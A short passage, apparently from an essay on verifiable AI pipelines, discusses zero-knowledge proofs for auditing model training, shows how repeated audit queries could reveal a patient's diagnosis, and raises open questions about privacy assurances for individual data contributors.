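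Zero-knowledge proofs go further. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies them to the training of decision trees, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* suggests that a company could use them to answer an auditor's question by computing the answer privately and proving it correct. The proof hides everything except the answer, but the answer can still reveal private information about a patient. If the auditor asks how many patients under 18 had a dangerous mole, and asks again after one patient leaves, the difference reveals that patient's diagnosis. The hospitals would have to add noise to both answers and count the privacy loss from each towards the total ε.

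It is also unclear what a patient could learn from these records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists this as an open research question: which attestations could give meaningful privacy assurance to a person who contributes a single training record?
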